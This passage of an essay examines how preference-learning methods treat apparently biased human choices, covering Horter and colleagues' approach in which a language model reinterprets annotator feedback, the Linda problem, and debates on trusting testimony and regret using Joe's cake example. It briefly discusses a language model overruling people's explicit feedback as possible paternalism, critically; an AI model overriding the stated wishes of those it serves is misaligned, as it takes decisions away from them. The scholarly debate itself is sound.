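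The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. One problem Horter and colleagues discuss describes Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A judge can call this an error without knowing what anyone wants. But in the larger data set, the "unbiased" answer is the option that scores lowest on the data set's own measure of bias. The results show that the method can recover answers the researchers had designated as correct, but not what it does when sincere annotators want different things.

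Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that bias may hide, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This does restrict the method, but such experiments usually establish how a group behaves on average, and they can't show that a particular annotator who recommends finishing the course has made a mistake.

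### Testimony and regret

An alternative is to ask the annotator. Bernheim and Rangel would accept a person's statement that a choice was a mistake if the mistake came from neglecting or misunderstanding some information. An observer can often check such a claim by testing what the person knew. Accepting it assumes only that the person would want to know the facts when choosing.

Relying on a statement such as "I shouldn't have eaten the cake" requires more trust. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden consider the suggestion that Joe's regret reveals a true preference for fruit. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and isn't hungry. But if he hadn't had enough money for cake at the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat fruit.

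In the notation of the cake example, suppose that Joe's choices in the cafeteria give D + b = 1, and that his statements in front of the mirror give D + c = −1, where c is the mirror's influence. There are two equations and three unknowns, so the answer depends on which setting one trusts:

| Assumption | Joe's preference for cake, D |
|---|---|
| The mirror has no distorting influence (c = 0) | −1 |
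| The cafeteria has no distorting influence (b = 0) | 1 |
| The two distort equally in opposite directions (c = −b) | 0 |

Treating regret as the truth means choosing the first row. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't help because, as Infante and colleagues point out, his answer may depend on where he is when asked. Regret can also follow a sensible choice. Someone who turns down an umbrella on a clear morning may regret it in the afternoon without having misjudged the chance of rain.

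Testimony is stronger evidence when it stays the same across settings. If Joe regrets the cake when hungry and when full, at the counter and at home, nobody has to decide which moment to trust. The same is true of a smoker who says they want to quit even while lighting a cigarette. Relying on testimony still assumes that people's words are a better guide to what they want than their behaviour, and that the same pressure isn't shaping their answer everywhere. A smoker might always say they want to quit only because others expect it.
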